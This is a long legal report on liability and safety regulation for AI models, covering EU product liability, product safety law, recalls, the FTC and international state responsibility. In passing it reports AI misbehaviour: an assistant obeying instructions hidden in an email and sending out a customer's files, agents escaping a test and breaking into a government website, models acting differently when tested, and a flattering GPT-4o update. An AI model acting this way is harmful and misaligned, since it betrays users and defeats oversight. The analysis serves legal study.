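Once one user has proved a defect in a chatbot, other users may find it easier to prove the same defect. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that if a series of pacemakers had an abnormal risk of failure, a court could treat every pacemaker in that series as defective. This reasoning fits chatbots well because their users normally share the same model, unless the problem comes from what the chatbot has learned about one person.

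### Getting the evidence

The user has her own chat history but not the companies' test results. Under Article 9, once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present complex material in an understandable form. Judges can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them.

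The duty is a large change in some countries. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update by the law firm Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules on producing documents.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the user sues only the French company, she may get its instructions to the model but not the developer's safety tests, so she should sue both. The companies can also ask for her evidence, which could include her medical records and her other private conversations.

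### When a court presumes the rest

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but lightens it. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. What an AI defect typically causes will be easier to show once there have been similar cases.

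The most important presumption for AI applies when technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the claimant does not have to explain how the model works.

Suppose experts estimate a 65% chance that the chatbot caused her illness. Some European courts normally require near certainty, so she could lose under the ordinary rule. Under this presumption, 65% would probably be enough. At 40%, she would probably still lose, because "likely" usually means more likely than not, although the Directive does not define the term. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with records showing that her illness began before she used the chatbot.

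A third party's crime is less of a defence for a manufacturer under the EU rules than it might be in the United States. If a product's defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a product's security flaw. If someone made a poison with a model's help, the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the poisoner, but the victims would still have to establish that the model was defective and contributed to their injuries.

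### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Article 11 removes that defence when the defect results from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it after release, so it is liable for defects introduced by an update as well as those present at launch.

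A developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the developer knew. In a 1997 case about British law, an adviser to the Court of Justice gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find. AI researchers publish online in English, so developers will seldom have that excuse. They will be able to use the defence less often as they share more safety findings.

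For a model that stays under the developer's control, the relevant period continues after release. Suppose a developer launches a model in December 2026, researchers describe a dangerous flaw in March 2027, and the flaw injures someone in June. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the flaw was unknown in December. A developer that publishes a model's weights might argue that its control ended when others downloaded them, because it can release a new version but cannot replace their copies.

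The injured person has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her claim also expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury's symptoms emerge slowly. If the chatbot came out on 10 December 2026, her claim would normally expire on 10 December 2036 unless she had already sued. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, but an ordinary update does not.

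### Released on 1 December or 10 December?

The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied the new rules to products released after 9 December 2026 and kept the 1985 Directive for products released before that date, so neither covered products released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing the starting point to "after 8 December 2026".

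| What happened | Which rules apply |
|---|---|
| Chatbot released on 1 December, with no substantial change | Old |
| Released on 1 December, substantially modified on 5 December | Old |
| Released on 1 December, minor update on 10 December | Old |
| Released on 1 December, substantially modified on 10 December | Probably new |
| Released on 10 December | New |
| Released on 10 December, using a model on sale since 1 December | New for the chatbot, perhaps old for the model's developer |

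Under the old rules, the user in Budapest might have to argue that a hosted chatbot is a product at all, and she would not have the new rights to evidence or the new presumptions. The date can also matter after a disaster, because the 1985 Directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect, and the new Directive does not. Germany set its cap at €85 million. If a chatbot injured 10,000 people who each lost €50,000, they would be owed €500 million, but the cap would limit them to an average of €8,500 each. They could seek more under ordinary German law only by proving fault.

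If product safety law has no test for substantial modification, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Correcting spelling mistakes would not qualify. Turning an office assistant into a companion that remembers users' fears probably would. An AI system's continuous learning can also qualify. Developers therefore have an incentive to list as many future changes as possible in their first assessment.

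The recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one, but the provision on the starting date does not mention modifications, so a developer could dispute the fourth row of the table. Courts will also have to decide when a hosted chatbot reaches the market. The Commission's general guide to product rules treats each item as released separately, which works for physical goods such as toasters but is harder to apply to a hosted chatbot. A user who first subscribed on 10 December could argue that her access was a new supply, while the company would reply that it had released a single piece of software on 1 December.

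### What the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for some kinds of loss. If an AI agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs, the family can recover the cost of restoring them. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a customer gets nothing under it if an agent sends €30,000 to the wrong account. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company whose files an agent destroys also has no claim under the Directive. These customers and companies would need a claim in contract, negligence or another national law.

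Invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the new rules. A person whose conversations are leaked can seek compensation under data protection law, and a job applicant rejected by a biased model has to rely on discrimination law.

The exclusion for free and open-source software applies only outside commercial activity. If a university publishes a model and a company builds it into a paid chatbot, the company is liable for the model's defects and the university is not. A large developer that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service would have trouble claiming the exclusion. Some downloadable models may not qualify as open source, because their licences restrict how people can use or modify them.

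The Directive also gives little protection to people harmed by a model during testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. This defence would probably protect a developer whose agent escaped from a test in California and damaged a European's computer. But commercial use in the EU might count as putting a model into service, even if the developer built it only for its own staff.

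### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault, would have helped with some of these cases. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. It also covered companies and any kind of damage that national law recognised. According to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025), the proposal would, for example, have made it easier for people to sue if AI had discriminated against them when they applied for a job.

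The proposal would not have introduced strict liability, so claimants would still have had to prove fault. Its withdrawal makes little difference to the user in Budapest, because she can still claim under the Product Liability Directive. It matters more for the rejected applicant and the company whose files were destroyed.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The announcement followed a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's approach to AI. His criticism may have influenced the Commission, but according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the proposal's future already looked doubtful before the summit. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* likewise argues that the proposal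 was always vulnerable.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the AI Liability Directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The new Product Liability Directive already treats the two much alike when consumers are injured. Her case for extending liability to testing and development is stronger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But regulators enforce that Act mainly through orders and fines, which do not compensate the owner of a damaged computer.

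### Which countries are ready?

A directive normally binds companies only through national law, and each EU government had until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary legislation. Reed Smith found in August that only three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished. Twelve others had drafts, including Germany, where parliament held a first reading in March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

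The law of the injured person's home country normally applies if the company sold the product there. This helps the user in Budapest, but if she lived in Madrid she could have a serious problem. In 1994 the Court of Justice ruled that an Italian woman could not enforce her right under an EU directive to cancel an English course against the company that sold it, because Italy had not yet implemented the directive. A Spanish court would have to interpret existing law in line with the new Directive as far as possible. If that failed, the user might be able to sue Spain for her loss.

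National laws will also differ slightly. Finland plans to keep holding manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, which the Directive permits. Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test for excessive difficulty, but Reed Smith questions whether it complies with the Directive's general ban on stricter national rules.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old directive. The Act imposes strict liability for physical goods, so a chatbot used through a website probably falls outside it. A user in Liverpool would therefore have to prove negligence. Northern Ireland has to implement the new Directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, so a user in Belfast should have a stronger claim.

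The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Law Commission's proposals, published on its *Product liability* page in October 2026, are close to the new EU rules. They would cover software and AI systems, compensate people for lost data and extend the final time limit to 25 years for hidden injuries. They would also expressly cover the design features of social media, which the EU's definition does not mention. The presumption of defect looks narrower, since it would apply only when the evidential difficulties were exceptional. Consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to make final recommendations late that year, so Parliament is unlikely to change the law before 2028.

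Businesses may have to wait longer for help, because the UK government plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026). The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Those affected could recover almost none of that under the 1987 Act or the new Directive, even if defective software had let the hackers in.

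## Checking a model against product safety rules and technical standards

Product safety law applies when a manufacturer decides whether a product is fit to sell, whereas liability rules compensate people after a model has hurt them. Lawmakers designed product safety law for goods such as ladders and lathes, which have one main use and work the same way every time.

Suppose a developer supplies one model in three forms, each subject to different safety rules. Anyone can use it as a chatbot on a website. Manufacturers build it into their products, including a robot that moves crates around a warehouse. Customers can also install it on their computers as an assistant that reads files and sends emails.

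### From risk assessment to recall

Most EU product laws follow a sequence that suits the warehouse robot well:

1. **Essential requirements.** The law sets goals and leaves the engineering to the manufacturer. The robot must not crush people, but no statute says how many sensors it needs.
2. **Risk assessment.** The manufacturer states what the robot is for, lists the hazards of that use and of foreseeable misuse, and reduces them.
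3. **Testing.** The manufacturer tests the robot, usually against a technical standard. For some riskier products, an independent assessor approved by a government, called a notified body, must also check it.
4. **Declaration of conformity.** The manufacturer signs a statement that the robot meets the requirements and puts the CE mark on it.
5. **Market surveillance.** Authorities inspect products on sale and can demand the manufacturer's files.
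6. **Corrective action.** If the robot proves dangerous, the manufacturer repairs, withdraws or recalls it.

For most products, no official sees the manufacturer's file before the sale, so the system depends on manufacturers assessing their own products honestly and on authorities catching those who don't.

### Who writes a harmonised standard

If the robot maker follows the harmonised standard for emergency stops, authorities presume that its emergency stop meets the legal requirement. Without a standard, the maker has to argue from the general wording of the law, and the authority may disagree.

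The European Commission requests these standards for AI from CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards organisations. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each finished standard against the AI Act. The presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

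Many of the experts on such committees work for companies that sell products, and their choices largely decide what the law requires in practice. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest required free access to four standards, three of them for toys, because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

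### Late standards and the AI Act's delay

The AI standards are well behind schedule. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to skip the final vote on a draft that had done well in consultation and to leave comments from the consultation for the next version, as described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first version may therefore contain flaws that its writers already know about.

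CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work on AI systems. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. Drafts of two more technical standards went out for comment in May: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and a cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, with publication planned for January 2027. A developer can therefore already earn a presumption that its procedures are in order, but cannot yet earn one that its system is secure.

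EU lawmakers responded by postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates:

| High-risk AI system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-alone**, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
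| **Built into a regulated product**, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models, have applied since August 2025, and the delay did not affect them. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the amending regulation states that such codes give no presumption of conformity. The older safety laws were not postponed either, so they matter more until the delayed rules apply.

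### The same model under different safety laws

| Form of the model | Main EU safety law | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| **Website chatbot** | General Product Safety Regulation, if it covers software | The developer |
| **Part of a warehouse robot** | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | The robot maker, and a notified body if a learning system performs a safety function |
| **Part of a diagnostic tool** | Medical Device Regulation | The toolmaker, and usually a notified body |
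| **Installed assistant** | Cyber Resilience Act, in full from 11 December 2027 | Usually the developer |

#### A chatbot

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation clearly covers a smart speaker, though it may not cover a website chatbot. If the speaker runs on an online model, whoever assesses the speaker must also consider the model, because the regulation covers the effect of outside elements that determine how a product works.

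If the regulation does cover the chatbot, a safety assessment must consider its ability to learn and the risk to vulnerable users such as children. A developer outside the EU needs a responsible company or person within it. The developer must also make sure that the authorities are told without undue delay of any death or serious illness the chatbot causes. However, the regulation defines safety mainly in terms of consumers, so it fits a case where the chatbot persuades a user not to take her medicine much better than one where a terrorist uses a model's help to infect strangers.

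American law offers less. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 covers "articles" sold to consumers, a word that hardly describes a website. The agency that enforces the act does not approve products before sale. It must rely on an industry's voluntary standard if that standard adequately reduces the risk and most companies are likely to follow it.

The Act does cover toys. In November 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, reported that a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model had told testers where to find knives and had discussed sex. The toy's maker suspended sales. OpenAI cut off the maker's access, a step that could affect every bear at once, which no toy recall can do.

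#### A robot or a medical device

How the rules apply to the robot depends mostly on what the model controls. The model performs a safety function if it decides when the robot stops, but not if it only turns spoken orders into routes and a separate laser scanner stops the robot when someone steps in front of it. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *EU Trends and Developments*, explain that high-risk AI that performs a safety function needs an outside assessment. If the machine's behaviour evolves by itself, the manufacturer must also log safety-relevant decisions and make sure that people can always intervene. Engineers therefore have a good legal reason not to let the language model control the emergency stop, and this is probably sound engineering as well.

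The amending regulation exempted AI in machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on workplace risks, points out that the essential requirements apply in full even though no harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation yet deals with AI. Robot makers may use the AI Act's standards until one does.

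Medical device law depends even more on intended use, which a manufacturer sets through its labels, instructions and advertising. A company that builds the model into a tool for reading scans is making a medical device. A general chatbot can give a patient the same opinion of the same scan without being reviewed as a medical device, so long as its developer does not offer it for diagnosis. Intended use is a sensible test for products like thermometers, but here it means that the company that is open about what its product does faces the strictest review.

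American medical device law offers a useful way to handle frequent updates. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan states what may change and how the company will test each new version, and updates within the plan need no new application. This works for software that reads medical scans because it has one task, so the company can measure whether an update made it worse.

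#### An installed assistant

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It applies to an assistant installed on a device, and to the developer's servers if the assistant cannot work without them. It mostly does not cover a chatbot that people reach only through a website.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. From 11 December 2027, new products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market, and manufacturers must normally supply security updates for at least five years. The first supporting standard appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the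 Cyber Resilience Act*.

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and the assistant obeys them and sends the attacker the customer's files. That looks like an exploited vulnerability, and the developer should report it within a day. The later duty is harder to meet, because nobody knows how to make a language model fully resistant to hidden instructions. Authorities will have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

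If a customer persuades the assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent, the Act probably does not apply, even though this failure is much more dangerous than the other one. The Act protects the security of products and data, and the customer has not broken into or stolen anything.

### What a recall means for software

Regulators have applied recall law to a system that learned its behaviour, the software that drives the taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways, including seven cars on one day near San Francisco. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, records that the company restricted freeway driving and then updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars in two weeks. Waymo owned every car, so it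 had no other owners to notify.

The problem came back, with eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

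One recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo finished the update for it on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall, for closed lanes, still has no fix, so Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways. Both are legally recalls, although neither required a car to go back to a garage.

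The record still helps the regulator check whether a repair worked. In 2025 Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would file a recall for a software fix after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo filed one that December, by which time every affected car had the update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The agency is now investigating again because most of the violations in its new inquiry happened after the fix. A mechanic can see that a new brake hose is in place, but evidence that a repair to learned behaviour worked takes time to collect, because it consists of the absence of further incidents.

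Two features of American vehicle law would suit AI. NHTSA can require a recall for a safety defect even if the manufacturer broke no technical standard, which helps when standards are delayed. A good overall safety record also does not excuse a specific defect. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but it still had to address the defect involving closed lanes.

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has as much control over it as Waymo has over its cars. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, without an order from any regulator, because the new version flattered users too much. The EU defines a recall as a measure to get a product returned, which fits such a case badly, but the broader duty to take corrective measures would cover it.

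### Where frontier models do not fit

A risk assessment starts from what the product is for, and a general model has no single purpose. The developer can forbid medical or legal use in its terms, but it must also consider foreseeable use. People can be expected to ask a chatbot about almost everything, so the list of hazards would have no obvious end.

Testing is also difficult when failures are rare. If a developer sees no dangerous answers in n test conversations, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of such answers is below about 3/n.

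- To show a rate below one in a million, it needs about 3 million test conversations without a failure.
- A chatbot at exactly that rate, with 100 million conversations a day, would still give 100 dangerous answers a day.

The test result holds only for the version tested and for users who behave like the testers. An update, a new set of instructions from a business customer or a clever new prompt can make the result unreliable. A company that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties under the General Product Safety Regulation, much as it does under the Product Liability Directive. A company that changes a model may not know until afterwards that the risk has grown.

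There is no agreed test for the worst risks. Developers ask models hard questions about viruses or set them hacking tasks, and a model that succeeds has the capability. A failure proves less, because a more skilled tester might have got the answer out of the model, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. There is also no agreed pass mark. A standards committee can specify how strong a ladder must be because engineers know what people weigh, but no one has comparable figures for how much help a model can safely give an amateur biologist.

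A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. In 2023, someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers, and copies spread faster than the company could have them removed. An authority could order a developer to stop offering a download, but it could not remove the copies already on private computers, so the check before release has to catch nearly all of an open model's problems.

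Most of these laws also apply too late to prevent harm during training, because they take effect only when a company places a product on the market or, in some cases, puts it into service. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, where the company was not selling anything. A developer could also use a powerful model to write the company's own code for months without supplying the model to anyone. Workplace safety law protects the developer's staff during that time, but not the owners of computers that an escaped agent attacks.

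### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework require

Many developers cite two voluntary documents in place of a product standard. The first, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. A company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects on people outside the company, decide how to treat those risks, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, as they did for Anthropic in January 2025.

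The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, also in 2023. NIST does not certify anyone against it. The framework groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out where a system will operate and whom it could affect, and measuring means testing for the risks found. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds more specific risks, including that a system could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

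Neither document sets a limit on acceptable risk, and NIST states that its framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Two developers could both follow ISO/IEC 42001, find the same 2% chance that a model would help someone cause an epidemic, and make opposite decisions about releasing it. Both could keep their certificates if they had followed their procedures and recorded their reasons. Certification is therefore poor evidence that a particular model is safe, although it is decent evidence that the company has someone in charge of managing risk. It also brings no presumption of conformity in the EU, because the Official Journal does not list the standard.

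### Standards as evidence of care

American courts generally let a jury hear that a company followed a recognised standard, but the jury can still find the company negligent. A developer that ignored the NIST framework would have to explain why, particularly if its competitors followed it. A developer that adopted the framework and then overrode the findings of its own risk assessment might be worse off, since the plaintiff could read that assessment to the jury.

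Meeting technical standards can help a manufacturer less under strict liability. In 2023 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a worker who had fallen through a mobile scaffold, although the trial judge had not let the manufacturer tell the jury that the scaffold met industry and government standards. The manufacturer's care was irrelevant because the question was whether the scaffold was defective. A developer sued in Pennsylvania over a chatbot's design might likewise be unable to tell the jury about its ISO certificate.

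A similar distinction may matter in Europe. In *Product Risks Today* (2026), the law firm Freshfields doubts that breaking a process rule, such as the duty to keep a risk management system, is enough by itself to make a product defective, because the product can still be safe. However, the firm thinks such a breach could lead a court to presume a defect, which the manufacturer would then have to disprove.

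### Safety claims and the FTC

Where no safety rule covers a model, American regulators can still act on its developer's claims about it. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a developer that advertises a model as unable to help with biological weapons must already have evidence for that.

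The FTC has applied these rules to AI products. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating what they could detect. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. In 2025 the agency challenged Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was only 53% accurate in tests on general writing.

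Frontier developers make promises of this kind in their safety policies and launch announcements. "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" is a factual claim that the FTC could check against company records, but "Safety is our highest priority" is probably too vague to enforce. The agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier when the customer is a business buying a coding agent than when it is someone using a free chatbot.

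The FTC has limited remedies for deception. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for violating an existing FTC order, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling took away its main way of recovering customers' money. A developer can also reduce its legal exposure by promising less, which would leave the public knowing less about how it tests its models. The FTC's separate power over unfair practices does not depend on a promise, but the agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. To apply this test to a model that is useful every day and might one day contribute to a catastrophe, the agency would need the same risk estimates that the standards committees lack.

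## Working out what international law requires of states that host AI developers

Product law gives injured people and regulators a way to act against a developer. A government whose country suffers harm from a foreign developer's model can also turn to international law, but there it usually has to complain about another government, the one that hosts the developer. Its lawyers would ask four questions:

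1. Does the developer's act count as an act of the host state?
2. If not, did the host state break its own duty to prevent the harm?
3. Which states are entitled to complain?
4. Can any court hear the complaint?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody was hurt, but the facts are well documented, so the case is a good test of how far a claim against the United States could get.

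### When a company's act counts as the state's

The rules on attribution determine when an act counts as the act of a state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and the International Court of Justice accepts that the articles largely reflect customary international law. Under these rules, a private company's conduct does not normally count as an act of a state.

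A state is responsible for what its organs do, including soldiers, spies and local officials, even when they disobey orders. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman and shot him when they failed. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official position. A state is also responsible for what a private body does when it exercises governmental power under national law. A railway company with its own police force acts for the state when it arrests a passenger, but not when it sells a ticket. If a statute let a developer's model decide visa applications, those decisions would count as the government's, but the developer's chatbot business would not.

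A company's act can also count as the state's if the company follows the state's instructions or acts under its direction or control. The leading case concerns the contras, rebels whom the United States armed and financed against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for their abuses in general, because the United States did not have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A war crimes tribunal later preferred a looser test of overall control, but it was deciding a different question, and the Court kept the stricter test in 2007.

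Defence contracts and cheap land for data centres do not make everything OpenAI does an act of the United States. Even state ownership does not by itself make a company's conduct the state's, which matters for developers in China.

Under these rules, a state's responsibility for an agent that strays from its task may depend on who runs the agent. Suppose the US military wants an agent to map a foreign network, and it breaks into a hospital's network instead. If soldiers run the agent, the United States is probably responsible, because a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their orders. If a contractor runs it, the government can argue that it directed only the mapping and that the break-in was outside its control. A government could therefore reduce its legal exposure by paying a company to run its riskiest agents.

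### The host state's own duty to prevent harm

Most frontier developers are private companies pursuing their own business, so a claim against a host state will usually depend on the state's own conduct. The duty to prevent harm goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal wrote that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter.

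The *Corfu Channel* case added the element of knowledge. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the Court held Albania responsible because it had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. A state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The Court let Britain prove knowledge by inference, since Albania controlled the evidence, but it did not presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory.

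In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river between the two countries. In 2010 the Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly, but it did not find that Uruguay had failed to control pollution. It described the duty to prevent harm as a duty of due diligence, which requires suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". A host state with a good statute could therefore still breach the duty if it never checked whether developers obeyed.

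The International Court of Justice drew on all three cases in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state is responsible if it fails to take the measures within its power to prevent significant harm, not merely because harm occurs. The more likely and serious the harm, the more the state must do. More capable states must also do more, so the United States would have to do more than a small country that hosts one data centre. Due diligence can include assessing risks, taking precautions and consulting other states. The duty applies even when many companies in many countries cause the harm together and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The Court rejected the argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to its neighbour.

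### Does the duty cover AI?

Some AI accidents would fall under the existing environmental rule. If an AI agent opened the valves at a chemical plant and poisoned a river that flows into another country, it would matter little that software had opened them. The victims would still have to show that the host state had failed to act diligently. Stolen data and disabled computers are harder to fit into the rule, because nothing physical crosses the border.

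Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, argue that international law already covers such cases. They treat due diligence as a standard of conduct that appears in many separate duties, and they find two general ones that apply to AI:

| | *Corfu Channel* rule | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Acts contrary to another state's rights | Significant harm across a border, even from a lawful activity |
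| **What the host state must know** | It knew or should have known of the act | Scientific evidence of a risk can be enough |
| **When the host state is in breach** | The act takes place and the state had not taken reasonable steps | The harm occurs and the state does not compensate the victim |

The last entry fits poorly with the climate opinion, in which the Court treated a state's failure to act diligently as the wrongful act, rather than its failure to pay afterwards.

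Coco and Dias list uses of AI that could breach the no-harm rule, including intercepting private data in another country, disinformation campaigns and tests of AI-powered robots. They acknowledge that the International Law Commission limited its 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm to physical effects. But they also cite claims for the cost of relocating people and for anxiety about nuclear damage, as well as a 1936 treaty that made states responsible for certain harmful radio broadcasts. These examples show that states can agree to cover harm that isn't physical, though they are weaker evidence that states have accepted a general rule about it.

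Coco and Dias's argument about knowledge also goes rather far. They reason that AI is known to fail in situations it wasn't trained for, so a state should foresee the harm when someone uses it that way. But Albania knew about a particular minefield. If knowing in general that AI can fail were enough, every host state would count as knowing in advance about almost every accident. The argument better supports requiring risk assessments, since a government that knows a technology is unpredictable has good reason to check it.

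The most important critics are governments. In 2021 the United States told a UN group that it had not identified the state practice and legal acceptance that would make due diligence a general obligation. Britain and Israel have expressed similar doubts about cyberspace. Under the UN's own norms, which are expressly voluntary, states "should" not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Finland, France and the Netherlands, however, have called due diligence an obligation. Custom depends on what states do and accept as law, so it matters that the United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers, is among the doubters.

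The critics are right that the climate opinion proves less about AI than it seems to. The Court relied on decades of environmental treaties and set a strict standard partly because science had "indisputably established" the risk. But *Corfu Channel* was about naval mines, and the critics have to explain why a principle that covers mines would not cover an attack through a computer network. A court would probably accept that a government must try to stop an AI attack it knows is under way from its territory, but would be much less likely to find a general duty to regulate AI development in advance.

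### The claim that states must regulate against extinction

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for that duty, at least for the risk that AI could end humanity. They accept that experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2022 survey they cite, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

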